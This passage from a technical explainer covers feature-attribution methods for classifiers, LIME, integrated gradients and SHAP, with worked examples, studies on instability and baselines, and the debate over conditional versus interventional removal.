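4. Each copy gets a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. The program fits a weighted sum to the recorded probabilities and highlights the superpixels with the largest positive weights, usually five.

Ribeiro and colleagues wrote the whole procedure as one minimisation:

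$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(x_z) - g(z)\big)^2$$

Here $f$ is the classifier's probability for the chosen class and $x$ is the photograph. The list $z$ has a 1 for each visible superpixel and a 0 for each hidden one, and $x_z$ is the corresponding altered copy. $G$ is the family of permitted surrogates, which are weighted sums $g(z) = w_0 + \sum_j w_j z_j$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ adds up the surrogate's squared errors, weighted by $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$ so that errors on distant copies count for less. $D$ is the copy's distance from the original and $\sigma$ is the kernel width. $\Omega$ penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues made it infinite for any surrogate with more than $K$ non-zero weights, so that a person could take in the result. Nobody can solve this problem exactly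 in reasonable time, so they first chose $K$ superpixels with the lasso (a regression that sets most weights to zero) and then fitted the weights by least squares. By default, the software replaces least squares with ridge regression, which shrinks all the weights a little.

LIME recovers most of the right features when they are known in advance. Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers of book and DVD reviews that used at most ten words per review, and LIME found more than 90% of those words on average. But words are convenient units because deleting one leaves something that still resembles a review, and images have no such ready-made parts.

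### An example with four superpixels

In a hypothetical example, LIME divides a photograph of a mug on a wooden table into four superpixels: the mug, the left half of the table, the right half, and the wall. The classifier responds mainly to wood grain. Its probability for "mug" is 0.1, plus 0.6 if one or both halves of the table are visible, plus 0.2 if the mug is visible.

Four superpixels allow only 16 copies, so the program can use all of them instead of a random sample. Let a copy's weight halve with each hidden region, which corresponds to $\sigma \approx 1.2$ if $D^2$ is the number of hidden regions. These are the eight copies in which the wall is visible:

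| Visible besides the wall | Probability of "mug" | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| mug, left, right | 0.9 | 1 |
| mug, left | 0.9 | 1/2 |
| mug, right | 0.9 | 1/2 |
| left, right | 0.7 | 1/2 |
| mug | 0.3 | 1/4 |
| left | 0.7 | 1/4 |
| right | 0.7 | 1/4 |
| nothing | 0.1 | 1/8 |

Hiding the wall as well leaves each probability unchanged and halves the weight. With all 16 copies and weights of this form, the least-squares solution is simple. The fitted weight of a region is the weighted average probability over the copies that show it, minus the weighted average over the copies that hide it. For the left half of the table,

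$$w_{\text{left}} = \frac{0.9 + \tfrac12(0.9) + \tfrac12(0.7) + \tfrac14(0.7)}{2.25} - \frac{\tfrac12(0.9) + \tfrac14(0.3) + \tfrac14(0.7) + \tfrac18(0.1)}{1.125} = 0.83 - 0.63 = 0.2$$

The same calculation gives 0.2 for the right half, 0.2 for the mug and 0 for the wall, so the surrogate is

$$g(z) = 0.37 + 0.2\,z_{\text{mug}} + 0.2\,z_{\text{left}} + 0.2\,z_{\text{right}} + 0\,z_{\text{wall}}$$

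Hiding the whole table lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.3, while hiding the mug lowers it only to 0.7. But these weights make the mug look as important as either half of the table, because a sum of separate weights cannot represent "either half is enough". The surrogate's errors reveal the problem. With the whole table hidden, it predicts 0.57 instead of 0.3.

The result also depends on choices unrelated to the classifier. If all 16 copies count equally, each half of the table gets 0.3 and the mug still gets 0.2. If we divide a copy's weight by ten for each hidden region, the halves drop to about 0.05 and the mug ranks first. If the segmentation had made the table one superpixel, the table would get 0.6 and the mug 0.2 under any of these weightings, and the simple model would fit with no error.

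### Huskies and wolves

Ribeiro and colleagues' best-known experiment tested whether explanations help people notice a bad classifier. They deliberately trained a bad one to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs picked by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They passed the photographs through the first layers of Google's pretrained Inception network and trained a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) on the output. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

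The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions. Eight predictions were correct, and the two wrong ones were for a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow, the background or something equivalent.

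| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

That is a big shift for such a small group, but some of it may have come from asking the students twice about the same ten photographs, since no comparison group answered both rounds without explanations. Nearly half the students had also suspected snow from the start, when they could see two mistakes that pointed to it. But 13 more named snow after seeing the explanations, which are the most likely reason for the increase.

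The experiment suited LIME well because the cue filled a separate region that a superpixel could isolate. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no set of superpixels could explain a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tint covers the whole image. As with other heatmaps, the highlighted region does not show whether the classifier responded to snow or just to brightness. The 60 extra photographs gave the researchers better evidence about the cue, because they could compare the predictions with the backgrounds.

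In the 2016 paper, the researchers knew about the snow from the beginning, so the experiment shows that people can recognise a planted cue, which is easier than finding an unexpected one. Some later accounts describe the experiment as an accidental discovery. For example, an article from UC Irvine, where Singh later worked, describes a student's classifier that "seemed to work—at first". Researchers have also shown that explanations of this kind can be manipulated, which Garreau and Mardaoui call a well-known weakness.

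### Segmentation, fill and kernel width

The effect of segmentation in the mug example also appears with real classifiers. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 to sort scanned pages into 16 types and explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms. They varied the regions and kept the rest of LIME fixed. The agreement column below gives the rank correlation between repeated runs on the same page. For the insertion score, they restored regions to a blank page in order of importance and tracked the classifier's confidence, so a higher score means the top regions do more to restore the prediction.

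| Regions | Agreement between runs | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels (LIME's default) | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| Boxes around text | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Plain 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| Text boxes plus a 30 × 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.27 |

Telnoff and colleagues credit the improvement to regions that follow the structure of a document. That may explain the insertion score for text boxes, but it can't explain why a plain grid, which is the same whatever is on the page, gave the most repeatable results. A 4 × 4 grid has only 16 weights to estimate, and agreement fell steadily as they added finer grids to the text boxes. So the number of regions probably matters at least as much as how well they follow the document's structure.

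More worryingly, superpixels often obscured the classifier's use of a known spurious feature, the identification codes that appear on many pages in this dataset and help to predict the document type. Text boxes exposed the classifier's use of the codes, but anyone who had run LIME with its default settings might have concluded that the classifier was fine.

On biological images, *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) reports that an older segmentation algorithm beat quickshift by about a third, and that just retuning quickshift gained slightly more. *LIMEcraft* (2021) lets users draw the regions by hand, since a superpixel can cover parts of two objects. This helps users test a suspicion, but the explanation can then only be about things they thought to outline.

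The fill matters for LIME as it does for occlusion. Garreau and Mardaoui worked out its effect exactly for a classifier that is itself a weighted sum of pixel values. If $\lambda_u$ is the classifier's weight for pixel $u$, $x_u$ the pixel's value and $\bar{x}_u$ the fill, then superpixel $J_j$ gets

$$w_j = \sum_{u \in J_j} \lambda_u\,(x_u - \bar{x}_u)$$

If the fill resembles the original region, LIME gives that region a weight close to zero, however much the classifier depends on it. Suppose the mug classifier responds to brown and not to wood grain. LIME's default fill would replace the brown table with a flat patch of the same brown, so the probability would hardly change and the table would seem not to matter.

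Changing the fill colour does not reliably solve this. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) tried eight fills on a photograph that a network labelled "band-aid", including black, the average colour of the whole image and the average colour of the neighbouring superpixels. LIME did not rank the band-aid first with any of them. This is only one photograph, chosen because the default fails on it, but it shows that you can try several fills, look for agreement and still miss the object.

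There is also no principled way to set the kernel width. Gaudel et al. (2022) note in *s-LIME* that LIME's version for tabular data uses 0.75 without giving a reason. On a wine dataset, changing the width changed the explanation, and a width of 0.1 made every weight zero. A narrow kernel leaves too few copies with any influence on the fit, even though it seems more faithful to the aim of a local explanation. *Regional Explanations* (2026) adds that the choice gets harder as the number of features grows.

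### Disagreement between runs

Because the copies are random, two runs on the same photograph can highlight different regions. With 60 superpixels there are about $10^{18}$ possible copies, and LIME samples 1,000. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) showed that changing only the random seed changed the map for a photograph of a match stick. They also found, across several explanation methods and 1,735 ImageNet photographs, that a method's average accuracy score can stay the same from run to run while its explanation of a particular photograph changes.

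Estimates of how much LIME's explanations vary between runs differ widely. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) ran LIME with ten random seeds on each of 100 ImageNet photographs and compared the 20 top-ranked superpixels. Even with more than 2,000 altered copies of each photograph, the average overlap (Jaccard index) was about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, so two runs typically shared about 11 of their top 20. Lindl and colleagues also ran LIME ten times on each of 100 ImageNet photographs, but found an agreement of 0.889 among the rankings of the top ten, where 1 is complete agreement.

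The studies used different networks and different measures of agreement, but the kernel is probably the main reason for the gap. Both kernels have a width of 0.25, but they measure distance differently. In Tan and colleagues' formula, $D^2$ is the number of hidden superpixels. With 20 superpixels, a copy with one hidden has a weight of about $10^{-7}$, and a copy with half of them hidden has a weight of about $10^{-70}$. Almost no random copy then has any influence, so the ridge penalty shrinks all the fitted weights towards zero and their order is mostly noise. Garreau and Mardaoui describe a default kernel that uses the cosine distance, which depends on the proportion of superpixels hidden. By their formula, a copy with half of them hidden has a weight of about 0.5. Tan and colleagues' diagnosis is right for the kernel they analysed, but their figure of 0.4 likely overstates the instability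 most users of the image software see.

The proposed remedy, GLIME, draws copies near the original more often and then counts them all equally. One version converges to the same explanation as LIME and became stable with 200 to 400 copies. The framework also covers KernelSHAP, which is LIME with a particular weighting and no penalty. Another version adds random noise to the image instead of hiding regions, so it needs no fill. This makes it similar to SmoothGrad and changes what the weights mean.

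Other remedies work on different parts of the procedure:

- *OptiLIME* (2020) identifies random sampling as the main source of instability, and its method searches for a kernel width that balances stability against fit.
- DLIME does without random copies and uses clusters of real training examples, according to *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026). Its output is the same every time, but the fit can be poor where there are few training examples.
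- *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) starts from the fact that fair coin flips over many superpixels nearly always hide about half of them. With 60 superpixels, some 95% of copies show between 22 and 38. If the classifier recognises nothing in any of these copies, the regression has no differences to fit, and stratified sampling covers the possible copies more evenly.

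Stability is desirable, but it is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful to the classifier, because fixing the random seed would make every run identical without making the explanation more accurate.

### Masked photographs unlike any training photograph

A photograph with half its regions blanked out is very unlike those the network was trained on, so training did not determine how the network should respond to it. LIME uses the network's output for such a copy as evidence about the regions that are still visible, but the network may be responding to the blanks instead.

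In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) found that hiding parts of a photograph can shift a classifier's predictions to unrelated categories. They blacked out square patches of ImageNet photographs and ran a ResNet-50 on the results. The network classified a flatworm with patches missing as a "crossword puzzle" or a "jigsaw puzzle", both of which resemble a grid of black squares. Once a quarter of the photograph was missing, the predicted categories had little to do with the original one. With half of each photograph hidden at random, which is about as much as LIME hides in a typical copy, the predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated categories such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton".

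A superpixel can therefore get a large weight because hiding it completes a maze-like pattern, whatever the superpixel contains. Jain and colleagues computed LIME explanations for the ResNet with eight fill colours, and the top regions for different colours agreed little better than random selections would. They also hid the top-ranked regions, and the prediction changed no faster than when they hid random regions or regions taken from an explanation of a different network. That last result is ambiguous because the test also relies on blacked-out patches. If hiding any region changes the prediction, the test can't distinguish a good explanation from a bad one.

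Vision transformers can avoid this problem because they can process an image with the hidden patches left out instead of painted over. Jain and colleagues found that a transformer run this way mostly kept its original prediction or moved to a related category, and that the regions LIME picked for it were clearly better than random ones. A convolutional network needs a complete grid of pixels, so they retrained one with half the patches missing. This made its predictions much steadier under masking, but LIME then explains the retrained network rather than the original.

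Tabular data has a similar problem, because switching features off independently produces combinations that never occur. In *Explainability in machine learning*, a 2026 post on a blog by Bank of England staff, Cickovic and Serafino tested LIME and three other methods on synthetic data with 50 features. The methods ranked the features almost perfectly when the features were independent, but agreement with the true ranking typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8 when they were mildly correlated. The true ranking came from the process that generated the data, not from what each model had learned, so some of the error may come from the models rather than the explanation methods.

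Another approach fills the gap with realistic content. Agarwal and Nguyen did this in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) with an inpainting network, which invents plausible content for a missing region. Lindl and colleagues repeated this in 2026 with a better inpainter. On a standard measure of the distance between altered and real photographs, their copies scored 6.7, against 30.5 for LIME's default fill, and the band-aid now ranked first. Each explanation took about 12 seconds instead of 4, and agreement between runs was slightly lower (0.852 against 0.889).

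A good inpainter can also restore what it was meant to remove. When Lindl and colleagues hid three rose hips, a thin red rim remained around the edges of the superpixels, and the inpainter repainted the rose hips from it. Widening the hidden area by a few pixels fixed that case. It would not help with the mug, because an inpainter will fill a gap that has wood on one side with more wood.

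## Methods that divide the score among features: integrated gradients and SHAP

A gradient map is dark wherever the score is locally flat, even if the network depends heavily on the pixels there. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave an example with one input and one ReLU:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. Gradient maps therefore have a problem called saturation. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so a gradient map would show the input as irrelevant, even though raising it from 0 to 2 produced the entire score.

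Integrated gradients and SHAP avoid this problem by explaining the difference between the score on the actual input and a reference score, instead of the score's slope. They divide this difference among the features, and each feature's share is its attribution.

### Integrated gradients

The method needs a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the features being absent. For photographs this is often a black image. The program moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, which for a black baseline means gradually brightening the photograph, and averages the gradient along the way. It then multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the distance that the pixel has travelled:

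$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example above, with baseline 0 and input 2, the path runs through the points $2\alpha$. The gradient is 1 until $\alpha$ reaches ½ and 0 after that, so the integral is ½ and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the whole rise in the output.

The attributions always add up to the difference between the score on the input and the score on the baseline, a property called completeness. To prove it, write $\gamma(\alpha) = x' + \alpha(x - x')$ and apply the fundamental theorem of calculus, then the chain rule:

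$$F(x) - F(x') = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{d\alpha}F(\gamma(\alpha))\,d\alpha$$
$$= \int_0^1 \sum_i \frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}(x_i - x'_i)\,d\alpha = \sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x)$$

Completeness is a weak guarantee because it fixes only the sum of the attributions, not how they are divided among the features. A method that assigned the entire difference to the top-left pixel of every photograph would also be complete. The property is most useful for checking the numerical approximation, since a computer replaces the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the correct difference, and recommended adding steps if it was further off.

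They also used the method to find a fault in a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given protein. Several atoms received identical attributions despite being bonded to different atoms, which prompted the researchers to inspect the architecture. They found that it did not fully combine the information about atoms with the information about pairs of atoms, so the network could not tell these atoms apart.

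Two older methods, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT, also divide up a score. LRP passes the score back from the output, using a rule at each layer to divide it among the units below. DeepLIFT does the same with the difference between the score and its value on a reference input. Both methods avoid saturation by taking large steps instead of infinitesimal ones. But such steps do not combine across layers as derivatives do, and Sundararajan and colleagues showed that either method can give different attributions for two networks with identical outputs on every input. Integrated gradients gives such networks the same attributions because it depends only on the function that a network computes.

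### Choosing the baseline

The nine-pixel image used earlier to compare gradients with occlusion also shows how much the baseline matters. Its centre pixel is white, its corners are black, and its score is 1.8. A completely black image scores 0 and a completely white one scores 6. These are the integrated gradients for the two baselines:

$$\text{black baseline} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.32 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.29 & -0.13 \\ 0 & 0.32 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{white baseline} = \begin{pmatrix} -4 & -0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.8 \\ 0 & -0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

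The entries add up to 1.8 with the black baseline and to 1.8 − 6 = −4.2 with the white one, so both attributions are complete. The centre pixel gets most of the credit with the black baseline but none with the white one, because it is already white. The top-left corner gets a large negative share with the white baseline because it is black.

In general, a pixel that has the same value as the baseline gets an attribution of exactly zero. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) includes a photograph of a killer whale for which the map, made with a black baseline, leaves out the black parts of the whale. The paper also describes a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If the baseline is zero for every feature, a blood sugar of zero gets no attribution, even though it would be fatal.

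Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal. A low score isn't enough because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope so that its "elephant" score became zero, and attributions measured from that image would partly describe the microscope. A black image and an image of random noise both meet the two requirements, and they noted that black may give cleaner pictures of edges. Cleaner edges are a reason to prefer the picture, but they don't make black a better definition of absence.

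Other baselines also have defects. A blurred copy of the photograph favours fine detail, since a pixel that resembles its neighbours hardly changes when blurred. The image furthest from the photograph in pixel values avoids the whale problem, but it contains a lot of information about the photograph and so does not represent absence. Random noise will match some pixels by chance. Averaging over many random baselines removes the effect of these matches, but the user then has to choose a distribution of baselines instead of one baseline.

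*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out that zero can have an arbitrary meaning in tabular data. With an all-zeros baseline and a linear model, a person's gender gets no attribution if that gender is coded as 0. An average baseline removes this dependence on the coding, but then a person of average height gets no attribution for height.

The straight path from a black image to the photograph causes another problem. In the ImageNet network that *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* examines, the score for the correct class rises early along this path and then levels off. Most of the attribution therefore comes from very dark versions of the photograph. Few training photographs are that dark, so the explanation of a normal photograph depends largely on how the network responds to unusual images.

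### The Shapley value

SHAP divides the score using a rule from economics, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. The rule shares out money that several people have earned together when each person's contribution depends on who else took part.

Suppose Anna would earn 40 alone, Ben would earn 20 alone, and together they earn 100. If Anna starts and Ben joins her, she adds 40 and he adds 60. If Ben starts, he adds 20 and she adds 80. The Shapley value averages what each person adds over both orders:

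$$\phi_{\text{Anna}} = \frac{40 + 80}{2} = 60, \qquad \phi_{\text{Ben}} = \frac{60 + 20}{2} = 40$$

Working together earns them 40 more than the sum of what they would earn alone, and the rule splits this extra 40, the interaction, equally between them. You can't tell from the Shapley values that there was any interaction, because they would be the same if Anna earned 60 alone, Ben earned 40 alone and they earned 100 together.

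For a set $N$ of $n$ players, let $v(S)$ be what a group $S$ earns. The Shapley value of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. No other rule satisfies all four of these conditions:

- The shares add up to the total (efficiency).
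- Two players who add the same amount to every group get the same share (symmetry).
- A player who never adds anything gets nothing (dummy).
- If two games are added together, each player's shares in them add up as well (linearity).

SHAP applies this to a classifier by treating the features as players and the score as the earnings. The mug classifier from the LIME section gave a probability of 0.1, plus 0.6 if at least one half of the table was visible, plus 0.2 if the mug was visible. Whichever half of the table comes first in an order adds 0.6 and the other adds nothing, so averaging over all orders gives each half 0.3. The mug gets 0.2 and the wall gets 0. These shares add up to 0.8, the difference between the scores for the full photograph (0.9) and the fully hidden one (0.1).

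### SHAP and KernelSHAP

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed that LIME, DeepLIFT, LRP and three earlier methods based on Shapley values all explain a prediction with a surrogate of the same form, a constant plus one weight for each feature that is present. They then required the surrogate to have three properties. Local accuracy, which is the same as completeness, means that the surrogate matches the model's output when all the features are present. Missingness means that an absent feature gets a weight of zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of the others, its weight does not fall. Building on a result by Young (1985), they proved that the surrogate has all three properties only when the weights are Shapley values.

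A classifier usually can't run on half of its features, so $v(S)$ needs a definition. Lundberg and Lee defined it as the average output of the model given that the features in $S$ have their actual values:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

SHAP values divide the difference between a prediction and the model's average output among the features. The average is the starting point because it is the expected output when no features are known. For a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value of feature $i$ is $\phi_i = w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$, the feature's weight times its difference from its average.

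Computing SHAP values exactly for $M$ features requires $v$ for all $2^M$ combinations, which is hopeless for 60 superpixels. KernelSHAP estimates them with a weighted regression like LIME's. It drops the penalty on complexity and replaces LIME's weights with

$$\pi(z) = \frac{M - 1}{\binom{M}{|z|}\,|z|\,(M - |z|)}$$

where $|z|$ is the number of visible features. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights the regression over all combinations gives exactly the Shapley values. In practice the program samples combinations, so the result is an estimate.

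KernelSHAP gives most weight to nearly complete and nearly empty photographs, whereas LIME's weights fall steadily as more regions disappear. With the four regions of the mug photograph, KernelSHAP gives a weight of ¼ to a copy that shows one or three regions and ⅛ to a copy that shows two. With 60 regions, the copies that show exactly 30 have a combined weight of about 0.07, while the copies that show only one have a combined weight of 1, as do those that hide only one. The formula gives infinite weight to the copy with everything visible and the copy with everything hidden, which forces the surrogate to match the classifier exactly on both.

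KernelSHAP gives the mug 0.2 and each half of the table 0.3. Its surrogate correctly predicts 0.3 when the whole table is hidden, which LIME's surrogate got wrong. But when only one half of the table is hidden, it predicts 0.6 while the classifier outputs 0.9, so the new weights only move the error to different copies.

### What the uniqueness theorem establishes

The theorem determines how to divide the score once $v$ is fixed, but not which $v$ to use. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, listed the definitions of $v$ that researchers had used. Some retrained the model on every subset of features, some averaged over the missing features under various assumptions about their distribution, and others took the missing values from a baseline. Each choice gives a different set of Shapley values, and each set is unique for its own $v$. Sundararajan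 and Najmi concluded that the uniqueness result is therefore meaningless as a reason for preferring one method. That is a little strong, since the theorem does rule out some ways of dividing the score for a given $v$, but it cannot show that a particular set of SHAP values is the right explanation.

The properties also apply to $v$ rather than to the model. The dummy condition gives a zero share of the score to a feature that never changes $v$. If $v$ depends on how features vary together in the data, a feature the model ignores can still change $v$ and so get a nonzero share.

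Sundararajan and colleagues argued that integrated gradients is the only method that follows a single path from baseline to input and treats interchangeable features alike. They acknowledged that this does not rule out Shapley values, which average over many paths. Take the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because it is the smaller number along the whole path. Shapley values give each input ½, because neither can raise the minimum alone. Sundararajan and colleagues called a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". Other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) proved replacements, using different sets of conditions to single out integrated gradients within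 a class of attribution methods.

Some critics reject the conditions themselves. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that a rule for sharing earnings does not match what people want from an explanation, and advises against using it outside narrow settings where the numbers have a clear meaning. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for some functions of yes/no inputs, irrelevant features get larger Shapley values than relevant ones. It counts a feature as relevant only if it belongs to some minimal rule that explains the prediction. Someone who defines importance as average effect need not accept that definition, but the proof shows that the two definitions can rank features differently. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) uses completeness and linearity to prove limits on what SHAP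 and integrated gradients can reveal about a model's behaviour.

### Two ways to remove a feature

The most disputed part of $v$ is how to fill in the features that are not in $S$. Conditional removal draws them from cases in which the known features have their actual values. Interventional removal, also called marginal, draws them from the whole dataset regardless of the known features:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big], \qquad v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

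Here $\bar S$ stands for the missing features. The two definitions agree when the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by conditional removal, but this is hard to compute, so they assumed independence and used interventional removal as an approximation. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that interventional values equal the average of the values computed with each example in the dataset as a single baseline, so choosing a removal method is partly the same problem as choosing a baseline.

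Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, showed the difference with two features that are always equal. To make their example concrete, suppose that half the photographs in a collection contain both a keyboard and a monitor and the other half contain neither. A model outputs 1 if there is a keyboard and 0 if there isn't, and ignores monitors completely. For a photograph with both objects, $v$ has these values:

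| Known features | Conditional removal | Interventional removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Keyboard | 1 | 1 |
| Monitor | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With conditional removal, knowing about the monitor raises the expected output to 1, because every photograph with a monitor also has a keyboard. The keyboard and the monitor each get a Shapley value of 0.25, although the model never uses the monitor. With interventional removal, the keyboard gets 0.5 and the monitor gets 0.

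Interventional removal seems to give the better answer here, but to get the 0.5 in the monitor row, the program had to run the model on an input with a monitor and no keyboard, which never occurs in the collection. This is harmless for a model that ignores monitors. A second model, with the output $5 \times \text{monitor} - 4 \times \text{keyboard}$, gives 1 when both objects are present and 0 when both are absent, so it agrees with the first model on every photograph in the collection. Its conditional values are still 0.25 each, but its interventional values are −2 for the keyboard and 2.5 for the monitor. The interventional values differ between the two models only because the models give different outputs on inputs that never occur in the collection.

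### The case for interventional removal

Janzing and colleagues argue that attribution is a causal question about the program. A program's inputs cause its output, regardless of what causes what in the outside world, and someone can set one input while leaving the others unchanged. Interventional removal averages the effect of doing this. On this view, Lundberg and Lee's approximation was conceptually right and their definition was wrong, so trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional version more accurately would make it worse.

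The argument matters most in audits, because conditional removal may give a large attribution to a feature that a regulator has prohibited, even if the model doesn't use it. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on a small medical dataset to predict the progress of diabetes from ten features. The model used only three of them, but the conditional method gave non-zero attributions to the other seven. When no two patients share a value on any feature, fixing one value leaves only one patient in the data, and every feature gets the same attribution whatever the model does. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data caused this. Averaging over similar patients instead of identical ones helps, but the result then depends on how similar they have to be.

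Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, tested both kinds of removal on loans from the lending site LendingClub. They trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by attribution, and replaced up to ten of them, in ranked order, with their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was almost certain in advance, because for a linear model the interventional value of a feature is exactly how much the output changes when the feature is set to its average. Still, an applicant who wants to know what to change needs something like that number, because attributions spread over features that the model does not use would be useless to them.

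### The case for conditional removal

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, object that interventional removal tests the model on inputs for which training never determined its behaviour. In their example, the method keeps some pixels of a handwritten digit and takes the rest from other digits, and the resulting images don't look like digits. LIME has the same problem when it greys out parts of a photograph.

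They measured the resulting errors on artificial data for outlier detection. Each normal point had 20 features that were all noisy readings of one hidden value, and in each outlier the first five features had the wrong value. A detector identified the outliers with 100% accuracy. An explanation counted as correct if those five features received the five largest attributions. With interventional removal, about a quarter of the explanations were wrong when there was very little noise, and two-thirds were wrong at the highest noise level. Conditional removal made far fewer errors. Interventional removal mixes features from different points, which breaks the correlations between them and so produces outliers. Outlier detection is therefore an especially hard case for this method, and the error rates would not carry over to an ordinary classifier.

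In their other experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of people, but the interventional attribution for sex, averaged over the data, fell to zero. With conditional removal, the attributions were similar for both networks. So a company could remove a sensitive feature from the interventional explanation while changing few people's outcomes.

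As defenders of interventional removal can point out, the new network does seem to use features correlated with sex rather than the sex input itself, but that doesn't help the people affected. In the 2019 Apple Card case, which Cickovic and Serafino mention, women appeared to get lower credit limits than similar men although gender was not an input. An interventional method can only give gender a score of zero in such a case. Conditional removal can give credit to a feature outside the model, as Chen and colleagues showed with a model that predicts death within five years from four features. When they added body mass index to the explanation, it got a substantial share of the credit because it is correlated with the model's inputs, such as waist circumference. This can alert an auditor to a proxy, but it can't establish that the model is unfair with respect to that feature, since any correlated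 feature gets some credit.

Chen and colleagues think the choice between interventional and conditional values depends on the purpose. Interventional values are "true to the model" and suit most explanations of a model. Conditional values are "true to the data" and suit a scientist who uses the model to learn about something other than the model itself. They used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. When a sparse linear model picked a few genes from each correlated group, conditional values recovered more of the 40 than interventional values did, because they spread the credit across the group. But a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes gave similar results with interventional values. Choosing a suitable model may therefore be simpler than changing the method of explanation.

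Researchers still disagree about which version to use. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard and estimates it with large networks pretrained on many tables. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the widely used version for models built from decision trees, use interventional removal by default. A chart labelled "SHAP values" can therefore show either version. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity rating to a third variant, which draws each missing feature separately and so produces even more unrealistic inputs. Their rating is evidence of what people find easy to follow, not of faithfulness.

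In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of additive attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They propose a ten-item checklist for papers that report attributions, so that readers can see the assumptions and work out what the attributions measure. The checklist would not settle which assumptions are right.

### Reading attributions as facts about the world

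A SHAP value describes a model's output, but many researchers read it as a finding about customers, patients or other subjects of the data. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined more than 700 business papers that cited SHAP or LIME and found 150 that used either method. Of these, 42% drew conclusions about the data instead of the model. One paper claimed to show which smartphone features customers prefer, and another what satisfies hotel guests. A third recommended a model combined with SHAP as an alternative to ordinary regression.

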